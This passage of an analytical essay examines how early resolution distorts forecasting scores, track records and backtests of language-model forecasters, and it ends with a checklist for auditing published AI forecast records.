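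The drawback is that a forecaster who was right early can get a small score. On Metaculus' scale, where 0 is the score for guessing 50%, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the answer is Yes. If the Moon landing comes a quarter of the way through the question's scheduled period, someone who said 80% from the start gets only 17. Metaculus has dealt with early resolution since at least 2016, when its *New scoring system* described that year's change as fixing a concern about it.

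Days can be weighted unequally, as long as the weights depend on the calendar and not on when the event happens. In *Individual Foresight*, Schuler and colleagues (2024) compared several proper scoring rules using data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and recommended a Brier score with linear time weights.

### The proof about Good Judgment Open

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was improper. The site multiplied a forecaster's average daily score by her participation rate, the share of days on which she had a forecast. If a 100-day question resolved after ten days, someone who had forecast on all ten had a participation rate of 100%, not the 10% that counting all 100 days would give.

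In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise it never happens, and the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster reports G for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, her score is (1 − G)². If it doesn't, G counts for only two of the 52 weeks. Her expected score is

0.1 × (1 − G)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × G²

which is lowest at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%. She should say 74% when she believes 10%.

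The exaggeration is largest when the early period is a tiny part of the question. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that, the paper gives a best report of 99.86% because it enters the 1% as 1 in the formula. The correct result is 88%, which is still absurd for an event the forecaster thinks has a 1% chance of happening.

Sempere and Lawsen give a real example, a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before April 23, 2021. They think the consensus started far too high, though they don't believe forecasters did this on purpose. People who happen to start high get better scores and may take them as a sign of good judgment. But one question isn't enough to tell whether the scoring rule or a real fear of political trouble kept the forecasts high.

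Good Judgment told the researchers that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the flaw during the original tournament with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that sponsored the event, but other participants voted against correcting it. The platform superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

The flaw may have affected some of the tournament's findings, including the benefit of "extremizing" (pushing a group's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%). In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, extremizing accurate forecasts improves the expected score from 0.193 to 0.182 under the flawed rule but worsens it from 0.154 to 0.160 under a corrected one. They guess that the overall effect was small. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team, a lead too large for the flaw to explain.

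#### Has the site changed its rule?

Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, still describes much the same calculation. The site takes the average of a forecaster's daily Brier scores, subtracts the crowd's median score for the same days, and multiplies the difference by the forecaster's participation rate. Questions about events "before" or "by" a date generally close as soon as the event happens. The FAQ doesn't mention any adjustment for the days left until the deadline.

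However, it defines the participation rate as a percentage of "possible days" without specifying which days count. The rule is proper if those days run to the scheduled end of the question, but the flaw remains if they stop when the question closes.

A user can check whether the site still has this flaw from her own profile, which lists her Brier score, the median score and her relative score for each question. She can take a question that resolved early and on which she had forecast since the first day, and divide her relative score by the difference between her Brier score and the median. If the event came a tenth of the way through the question's window, a result of 1 means the site still has the flaw, and 0.1 means the site has fixed it.

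Sempere and Lawsen's proof also covers Foretell, which ran on the same software. RAND took over Foretell's successor but has since closed it and keeps only an archive.

The word "truncation" has opposite meanings in these sources. Metaculus scores the days after an early resolution as zero and calls this "score truncation". Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" to mean cutting those days off, so they praise Metaculus for not truncating.

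### When forecasters want their points sooner

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can have a reason to overstate the probability of an event if they get their points as soon as a question resolves and prefer to have them sooner. Sempere and Lawsen quote one of Foretell's top forecasters on whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. A Yes would bring him many points, but a No could come only years later, and he wrote that "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Foretell's improper rule gave him another reason to forecast a high probability, but the reason he described would also apply under a proper rule.

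Hoga and Lehmann work out how far such a forecaster should exaggerate. Let p be her true probability of a Yes, q the chance of an early Yes, and r her discount rate, so that an early score matters 1 + r times as much to her as the same score at the end. The chance of a late Yes is p − q, so the quantity she wants to keep low is

q(1 + r)(1 − G)² + (p − q)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G²

The first two terms combine to give

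(p + qr)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G²

This has the same form as in the first example, with a = p + qr and b = 1 − p. The best report is a/(a + b), or

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

For the 30% milestone, p is 0.30 and q is 0.20. If r is 0.5, the best report is 0.40/1.10, or 36%. If either q or r is zero, the best report is p. The logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses gives the same formula.

| Discount rate between the early and late dates | Best report when the true probability is 30% |
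|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 42% |

At roughly an ordinary interest rate, the exaggeration is under one percentage point. It matters only if forecasters are much more impatient for points or reputation than savers are for money. The last row matches the flawed average from earlier because that rule also gave the first forecast twice the weight after an early Yes.

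When only a No can come early, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a lower probability than she believes. With a 30% chance of Yes, a 20% chance of an early No and the same r of 0.5, her best report is 0.30/1.10, or about 27%. If both answers can come early, whether she should report too high or too low depends on which answer she thinks is more likely to come early.

### The same problem with date questions

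For a date question, the forecast is a curve G(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. Hoga and Lehmann score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If the event happens at time T and the question covers the period from 0 to τ, the score is

CRPS = ∫₀^τ (G(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The integrand is the Brier score at time t for the question "Has the event happened yet?", and the integral adds up these scores over the whole range. Lower scores are better, and the rule is proper.

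Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over 12 months and the event happens after three. Her CRPS is 1.75 months. If she had put all her probability on the six-month mark, it would have been 3 months, because the CRPS of a single-date forecast is the size of its error.

A site can calculate this score as soon as the event happens, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster's best curve is never below her honest one, so she reports earlier dates. Take a ten-year range with the true probability spread evenly and a discount rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously. Her best report for the first five years is

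(1 − e^(−0.5)) / (1 − e^(−1)) = 62%

instead of 50%, and her median moves from five years to 3.8. A forecaster with unlimited impatience would put everything on the earliest possible date.

If the event might not happen within the range, an impatient forecaster also reports a higher chance that it will. Metaculus scores date questions with a logarithmic rule instead of the CRPS, but Hoga and Lehmann's reasoning applies to proper scoring rules in general.

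### What Metaculus forecasts show

Researchers can't observe what a forecaster truly believes, so Hoga and Lehmann looked for a difference in calibration between two groups of Metaculus questions that they had classified by hand. Questions in the first group had a scheduled answer, while those in the second could resolve early only as Yes. If impatience distorts forecasts, people should be well calibrated on the first group but give probabilities that are too high on the second.

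One study compared 215,581 forecasts by 202 people, each of whom had made at least 80 forecasts on scheduled questions and at least 80 on early-Yes questions. When these people said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on scheduled questions but only 17.1% on early-Yes questions.

The groups also differ in topic. Elections, for instance, account for 25% of the forecasts on scheduled questions and 3% of the others. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were rare in their group, which made the groups more alike. They also compared each forecaster only with herself, in case different people prefer different kinds of question. For each forecaster, they fitted a straight line relating her forecasts to how often the events happened, with a separate slope for each kind of question, and then averaged the results.

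The slope was lower on early-Yes questions by 0.129, with a standard error of 0.012. Before the adjustments for topic and forecaster, the difference was 0.095, so the adjustments didn't make it go away. The average lines imply these forecasts:

| How often the event happens | Forecast on a scheduled question | Forecast on an early-Yes question |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
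| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

The gap is small for unlikely events and about nine percentage points at 70%. The bottom right figure is really 100.4%, which shows that a straight line doesn't fit well at high probabilities.

In the same study, miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on early-Yes questions and 0.002 on scheduled ones. Removing this difference would have made the early-Yes forecasts at least 3.5% more accurate.

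#### Is impatience the cause?

The difference in calibration is well supported, but the study's explanation for it is less convincing. The gap looks too large to come from impatience alone. In the two-period formula, going from 70% to 79% requires a discount rate of about 60%, even if every Yes comes early, and half of the forecasts had horizons of 118 days or less. People may be that impatient about reputation, but few would give up so much money to be paid a few months sooner. Prize money can't explain the gap, since Metaculus pays it after a fixed time.

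Hoga and Lehmann suspect that full impatience would have produced an even bigger gap, and that the gap was smaller because most people like to be honest and some don't know how the scoring works. But a general tendency to overestimate how soon things change would produce the same pattern without any impatience.

To separate the two, they point to questions that can resolve early only as No, where impatience should push forecasts down. Forecasts on these questions were lower, though the pattern was less clear. Most of the questions were about sports competitions, where an early No means a team has been knocked out. The result is some evidence of impatience, because people have no obvious reason to overestimate the chance of early knockouts. Low forecasts would be weaker evidence of impatience on a question such as whether a lab will keep its lead all year, because someone who expects too much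 change would also forecast too low.

If impatience distorts forecasts, it should distort a forecaster's first forecast on a question most, because that forecast usually has the longest wait ahead of it. The difference in slope was 0.124 when the researchers kept only first forecasts and 0.115 when they kept only last forecasts. The difference is larger for first forecasts, as expected, but the two numbers are too close to tell apart. The researchers couldn't group questions by how long the event actually took, because the quick group would consist of events that came sooner than people expected.

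Researchers could test whether impatience makes people forecast too high by giving two random groups the same window question. They would pay one group when the event happens and the other on a fixed date. If impatience is the cause, only the first group should forecast too high.

The data also provide little evidence about AI, which accounts for 2% to 3% of the forecasts. Impatience could distort forecasts of long-range milestones more, because the wait for a No is longer. But forecasts on several AI benchmarks have been too low, and an incentive to forecast high may partly cancel that error.

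### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four ways to deal with impatience and find drawbacks in all of them.

1. **Raise later rewards.** A site could pay more for scores that arrive late, but it would have to know each forecaster's discount rate. Suppose it pays 1.5 times as much at the end, expecting a rate of 50%, and the forecaster's rate is really 10%. In the 30% example, her best report is then 26%, so the site has replaced an upward bias with a downward one.
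2. **Evaluate and pay on a fixed date.** Hoga and Lehmann prefer this for most purposes because it is simple.
3. **Stop rewarding or scoring forecasts.** This removes the incentive to be accurate along with the incentive to exaggerate. It also can't stop people from gaining a reputation when a bold prediction comes true early.
4. **Correct the forecasts afterwards.** Rearranging the formula gives p = G(1 + qr) − qr, which turns a report of 36% back into 30%. But nobody knows q or r for a real forecaster, and the researchers warn against applying the size of their effect to other settings.

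One example of a fixed date replaces "When will China invade Taiwan?" with "Will China have invaded Taiwan on the 1st of January?" An invasion that has happened can't be undone, so this is still a window question, with only the evaluation moved to a fixed date. To forecast whether lab B will lead at any time this year, a site can likewise keep that question and hold the rewards until December 31, instead of asking who leads on that day.

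A site has to choose the right payment date and, separately, the right way to average daily scores. The table gives the best first forecast on the 30% milestone for a forecaster whose discount rate is 50%.

| | Paid when the question resolves | Paid on the scheduled end date |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops at resolution | 50% | 42% |
| Average covers all scheduled days | 36% | 30% |

#### What a fixed payment date costs

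Forecasters learn from their scores, so waiting until a fixed date to score a question delays feedback if the event happens earlier. The average delay, counting it as zero if the event doesn't happen, is longer for likelier events. On a 12-month question with a constant hazard rate, it is more than seven months if the event is 90% likely but less than one month if it is 10% likely.

A site can avoid most of this delay by announcing the answer at once and holding back only the prize money until the fixed date. This works less well for points, since a forecaster who knows the answer also knows roughly how she did and can tell her friends. Holding back rewards until the fixed date therefore removes the incentive from money but probably not all of the incentive from reputation.

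Another approach is to score forecasts before the outcome is known. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, by Witkowski and colleagues, proposes scoring each forecast immediately against a proxy for the answer. In tests on data from a large geopolitical tournament, the proxy version of the Brier score was competitive with ordinary proper rules when there were few questions. However, the score is only as good as the proxy. If a site used the crowd's forecast as the proxy and the crowd underestimated AI, someone who forecast more accurately would get a bad score until the outcome proved her right.

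### Locked-up money in prediction markets

Forecasters on a points site only have to wait for a question to resolve, but traders in a prediction market also tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the market pays no interest on the money it holds. A trader who thinks an event has a 1% chance expects 99 cents from a No contract, which is worth 0.99/1.05, or 94.3 cents, today. She will buy No only if it costs less than that, so the price of Yes has to be above 5.7 cents. An event that everyone considers 1% likely could therefore trade at 5 cents for months, and readers who took the price as a probability would overestimate the event's chance fivefold.

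For the 30% milestone, a Yes contract that pays at the end of the year is worth 28.6 cents today, and a No contract is worth 66.7 cents. A trader who believes the probability is 30% has no reason to trade when the Yes price is between 28.6 and 33.3 cents.

Paying out as soon as the answer is Yes narrows this range only a little. If an early Yes pays out halfway through the year, the Yes contract is worth 29.0 cents instead of 28.6. The No contract is still worth 66.7 cents, because the question can resolve No only at the end. The value of No sets the upper limit on the price of Yes, so that limit is the same for window and point-in-time contracts with the same probability and end date. Traders can sell before the end, but the buyer then has to wait for the payout.

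Holding all payments until a fixed date would make both sides wait equally but would also tie up money in contracts whose outcome everyone knows. A Yes contract that has already won but pays in six months is worth about 97.6 cents. A market can solve most of the problem by paying interest on the money behind open contracts. At 5% interest, the price range for the 30% milestone shrinks to a single price of 30 cents, whenever the contract pays.

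## Judging a track record while some windows are still open

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 20% chance of happening within ten years, and 20% is exactly right. At a constant hazard rate, about four of the events will happen in the first two years, and their questions will resolve Yes. The other 96 or so will stay open, because no question can resolve No until the ten years are up. Anyone who looks only at the resolved questions after two years will find that every event with a 20% forecast happened.

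| Years since the forecasts | Questions resolved | Share that resolved Yes | Average Brier score on resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 11 | 100% | 0.64 |
| 9 | 18 | 100% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 0.16 |

A forecaster who gave every question a 90% probability would have an almost perfect score of 0.01 until the last day, when it would jump to 0.65.

Forecasting sites continually open new questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a site opens 100 such questions every January for 12 years. By the end of the twelfth year, three batches have reached their deadlines, with 60 of their 300 questions resolved Yes. In the other nine batches, about 94 questions have resolved Yes early and none have resolved No. The site's record then shows 154 Yes answers among 394 resolved questions, or 39%, almost double the true rate of 20%.

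Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias and demonstrates it with a simulation of 100,000 events, each with its own distribution of possible dates and a random deadline. The simulated forecasts were calculated from those same distributions, so their probabilities were perfect. Lehmann measured their calibration at ten evenly spaced moments, the last at the end of the simulated period. The forecasts looked too low at every moment except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

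The bias also appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had a scheduled end after the collection date. One was the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 11, 2026. Including those 35 events raised the frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

That shift is small, but it would be larger in a record with more long windows. It can also hide a real fault in the forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann found that Metaculus forecasters give probabilities that are too high on questions that can resolve early only as Yes. The extra Yes answers among early resolutions make those forecasts look better than they are.

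The bias is reversed for questions about whether something will last, since those can resolve early only as No. The two effects don't usually cancel, because questions that can resolve early as Yes are about four times as common on Metaculus.

### Waiting for the scheduled end

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled end has passed by the day of data collection. In the 12-year example, this leaves 300 questions with 60 Yes answers, which is the correct 20%. The rule has to use the scheduled end because filtering by resolution date would still include early Yes answers from questions whose windows are open. According to Lehmann, Metaculus already corrects for this bias in its public track record.

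Early answers can still be used later. The Kabul question's deadline has passed since Lehmann collected the data, so a new study could include it along with the questions from the same period that resolved No.

How much data the rule discards depends on how long the windows are. Lehmann had to drop 35 of 2,018 events, but the rule would exclude an entire set of California earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008, because they all cover 30 years. In 2019, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was below 10%. Nobody can tell before 2038 whether the forecasts as a whole were too low, even though this one looks like a miss.

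The rule also leaves a record made up mostly of short windows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that were asked in a 2022 tournament and had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. The tournament was mainly about long-term risk, including risk from AI, and three years of results can't show whether either group is good at forecasting it.

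An auditor who can't wait for the window to close could estimate what the forecaster would have said about a shorter one. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk for the earthquakes. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes 3.8% over the first 11, which the auditor could score in 2019.

For AI milestones, this assumption can change the conclusion. In the example of 100 ten-year questions, a 20% forecast implies a 4.4% chance within two years if the hazard rate is constant, so about four early events would be expected. If the rate instead starts at zero and rises steadily, the same forecast implies only 0.9% within two years, and the chance of four or more events is about 1%. An auditor who assumed the rising rate would conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated AI progress. But the forecaster never stated a rate, so the auditor would partly be testing her own guess about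 it.

### Past questions as a test for language models

Researchers who test language models as forecasters seldom want to wait for answers, so many use backtesting. They restrict a model to information from before a past date and ask about events whose outcomes they already know. If they collect only resolved questions, the answer to any question whose window is still open must be yes, because the question could resolve early only if the event happened.

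Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The visitor could grade the prediction only if the answer were Yes. The reverse holds for a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was No.

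Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including those whose windows ended after January 2024. At least 3.8% of the questions were about events that had happened early. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

Even a few per cent of questions whose wording reveals the answer can matter. Suppose a model gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on the 10% of questions that do this and averages 0.20 on the rest. Its overall score falls to 0.18. That 0.02 difference is as large as the gap Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

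A model can exploit the leak only if it has information that the questions come from a backtest. It might learn this in training if the examples include many questions with distant deadlines and nearly all of those questions resolved Yes. Forecasts from a model that doesn't use the leak will look too low on the same questions. The flaw therefore inflates scores and favors models that exploit the leak over those that don't.

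The forecast date can leak the answer too, even when every deadline has passed. Suppose a test always asks for a forecast a week before the question resolved. If the deadline is in December and the test supplies news up to March, the question resolved early, so the answer is probably Yes. A participant in a 2022 competition for forecasting models pointed out that one could similarly score well by leaning towards Yes on dates long before the deadline. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal but doubted it was enough for a high score (Autocast, 2022, *The Autocast Competition*). They liked the suggestion of using random forecast dates, but left it for a possible later round.

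Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked at the time of the test. This is also Lehmann's rule, and it should be combined with forecast dates that don't depend on when the question resolved.

The rule doesn't stop other leaks. Some researchers write questions from old news articles, which mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of one such set correctly. Search engines can also leak information because their date limits are unreliable. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model's stated knowledge cutoff can also be a few months too early, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap after it or using only events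 from after the model's release.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, shows how to check whether such leaks matter. An automated judge flagged forecasts that might have drawn on later information. The developers first removed all the flagged questions and then, as a harsher test, replaced the forecasts on them with 50%. They concluded that leaks did not materially affect the system's performance. About 80% of the removed forecasts had no leak, so the check was stricter than necessary. But it only covers leaks through search, and a judge looking for those could miss an answer that follows from the deadline alone.

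### How current benchmarks handle open windows

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids backtesting by asking only questions with no known answer when the forecasts are due (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). A model therefore can't infer the answer from a distant deadline. About half the questions concern a data series on fixed dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and can't resolve early. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and some of these have long windows, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

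These market questions could still produce a surprisingly-early bias in the scores. The original design prevented this by scoring each open question against the crowd's latest forecast until the question resolved. In the example of 100 ten-year questions, the crowd should put the 96 open ones at about 16% after two years. The honest forecaster who said 20% would have an average score of about 0.03, and the one who said 90% would have 0.52. Both scores will change, but the ranking is already right. But the method relies on the crowd, and if the crowd underestimates AI, the method would penalise forecasters who don't.

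*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, reports that the present leaderboard instead bases its market scores on resolved questions. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and 57 of them had resolved by August 2026. The benchmark subtracts the market price's squared error on each question from the forecaster's squared error on the same question.

This adjustment reduces the bias, because an early Yes that surprised everyone worsens the market's score as much as the forecaster's. But it fully removes the bias only for forecasters who agree with the market. Suppose the market price is 20%, which is correct, and a forecaster says 30%. She beats the market by 0.15 if the answer is Yes and loses to it by 0.05 if the answer is No. On average she should score 0.01 worse than the market, but if only the early Yes answers are counted, she scores 0.15 better.

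Without the scheduled end dates, nobody can tell how much this affects the 57 questions. Superforecasters beat the market on them by 0.0173, a margin small enough that a few early answers could change it. One can check by removing any question whose window is still open and recalculating the margin.

The published scores also move while nobody changes a forecast. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on the benchmark's 100-point index. Their margin over the market stayed the same throughout. The index converts that margin with the formula

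(1 − √(C − 0.0173)) × 100

where C is the average squared error of the market price across the benchmark's resolved questions. As the pool of resolved questions got harder, C rose by 37% to 0.0769, which lowered the result. A reader who compared the two numbers would think the superforecasters had become less accurate.

During those months, an AI system from the company Cassi passed the superforecasters on market questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced this in July with caveats, including that results may shift as more questions resolve. The two sides also answered different questions, an objection raised in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this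 autumn, which should allow a more direct comparison.

Researchers can reuse resolved ForecastBench questions for backtests. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) used 1,646 market questions from the ForecastBench archive that had resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. A sample chosen this way can include questions with a 2030 deadline that resolved Yes early, but it excludes those still open. The prompt also includes the resolution date. If this is the day the question actually resolved, a date well before the deadline reveals the answer.

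*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies whether AI models make the same forecasting errors. It selected 568 Metaculus questions in a similar way, by whether and when they had resolved. Early surprises in such a sample would make honest forecasters all err in the same direction, which could make their errors look more alike than they are. Whether this happened depends on how many of the windows were still open.

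*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, doesn't accept backtests as conclusive evidence that AI has matched superforecasters, partly because many of the papers themselves report leaks. That seems reasonable for close comparisons. A backtest can still show a large difference between two models if neither has learned to exploit the deadlines.

### Scoring a date distribution before the window ends

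The problem largely disappears if forecasters give a probability for every date instead of a single deadline. After two years, an auditor can score the probabilities they gave for those two years. Lehmann considers this better than discarding data. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) explain how to do it in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*.

An event is right-censored if it has not happened by the time of observation, so that its date is known only to be later. An auditor can score forecasts of such events by stopping the continuous ranked probability score at a fixed cutoff, so that it adds up the forecast curve's squared errors only until then. An event that hasn't happened by the cutoff is correctly counted as "not yet" at every moment up to it. The auditor doesn't have to guess whether the event will happen later, and the method works even if it never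 does.

In a small example, Ana and Ben forecast the same five AI milestones, and each uses a single curve for all five. To keep the arithmetic short, an auditor reads the curves only at the end of the first and second years and adds up the squared errors. One milestone happens during the second year, and the other four are still open.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by the end of year 1 | 10% | 30% |
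| Probability by the end of year 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Score on the milestone that happened | 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65 | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 |
| Score on each open milestone | 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 |
| Average over all five | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Ben looks far better than Ana if we judge them only on the milestone that happened, but Ana looks better over all five because Ben's curve implied that about three would have happened by now. Neither score measures the accuracy of their forecasts for year 3 and beyond.

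Taggart and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 products that fail after six months on average. They compare a forecaster who uses her information perfectly with one who has the same information but predicts failures too early.

| What the auditor scores | Perfect forecaster | Forecaster who predicts too early |
|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
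| All products, up to 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| All products, up to 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 |

Lower scores are better, so only the first method gets the order wrong. Scoring the whole curve when the event has happened, but only the part before the cutoff when it hasn't, also fails. With a cutoff of two months, this compromise again put the forecaster who predicts too early in first place.

The cutoff can change which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. In the same simulation, a well-informed forecaster whose predicted failure dates were too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when scored up to six months, but lost when scored up to twelve. An auditor should therefore set the cutoff in advance. If she waits until a famous milestone is reached and sets the cutoff for the next day, she favours whoever predicted early dates.

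The method still works when most events haven't happened. Taggart and colleagues used it on two Australian systems that forecast when a river will reach flood level. In over 81% of the cases, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within the seven days covered. The systems still scored differently, at 3.29 and 3.74 hours, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

#### Medians and means

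Many people publish a single date instead of a whole curve. If that date is a median, an auditor can score it by treating any forecast or outcome after the cutoff as if it fell on the cutoff, then measuring the distance between the two. Suppose the cutoff is two years and a milestone happens after 18 months. A median of one year is off by six months. Medians of 7 and 30 years both count as two years, so they are also off by six months. The same approach works for other quantiles, such as the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure the milestone will have happened, and for ranges between two quantiles.

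The score is fair but often can't distinguish between forecasters who expect distant dates. In the simulation, two forecasters both had 90% dates after a six-month cutoff for about 97% of the products, and 10,000 cases weren't enough to tell which forecaster was better.

Means can't be scored this way because a mean depends on what happens after the cutoff. Suppose two people both give a milestone an 80% chance of happening after exactly one year. The first puts the other 20% at year 6, for a mean of two years, and the second puts it at year 16, for a mean of four years. Their forecasts are identical for everything observable by a five-year cutoff, so no fair scoring rule could rank one mean above the other. Both medians are one year. Someone who publishes an "expected date" for an AI milestone should therefore say whether it is a mean or a median.

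### Auditing a published record of AI forecasts

Suppose a newsletter reports that 15 of its 24 resolved AI forecasts came true. It had given the 24 an average probability of 35%, so it concludes that it has been too cautious about AI. An auditor finds that ten of the 24 have deadlines still in the future, and that all ten resolved Yes. Of the other 14, five came true, or 36%, which no longer suggests that the newsletter was too cautious.

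These steps would uncover that and other common problems.

1. Choose an audit date before looking at the results, and get the complete list of forecasts. It should include open and annulled questions, since a list of resolved ones hides how many windows are still running.
2. Record each question's opening date, scheduled end, actual resolution date and answer. Note whether a Yes, a No or either could have come early.
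3. For questions with a single deadline, keep those whose scheduled end has passed. Report how many this removes and what the results were with them, so that readers can see the size of the bias. The 4% that traders gave in May 2026 to a FrontierMath Tier 4 score of at least 90% by the end of the year belongs in an audit in January 2027, together with the milestones due by then that AI didn't reach.
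4. Score date distributions up to the audit date. With nested deadlines, score each one that has passed. If someone gave 10% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2028, the first number can be scored two years before the second.
5. Don't count an open window as a No. If the record has little else, convert the forecasts to a shorter window at both a constant and a rising rate, and publish both results separately from the main score.
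6. Pick the forecast to score by the calendar, such as the one that stood 30 days after the question opened. The last forecast before an early Yes may have been made when the news was already out.
7. If the forecaster is an AI model and the questions are from the past, look for leaks through search and training data. Then repeat the analysis without the suspicious questions, and again with 50% in place of the model's forecasts on them.
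8. Compare the record with a simple alternative on the same questions, such as the market price on the day of the forecast. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the price they had been shown. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the price and none was better.
9. Allow for forecasts that succeed or fail together. With 100 independent questions at 20%, the number of Yes answers has a standard deviation of 4. If each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, it is 13, so a total of 35 would be unremarkable. AI milestones are likely to be correlated, because one strong model can reach several of them in the same month.
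10. State the length of the windows that the score covers. A good record on questions of up to a year is weak evidence about a forecast for 2040.
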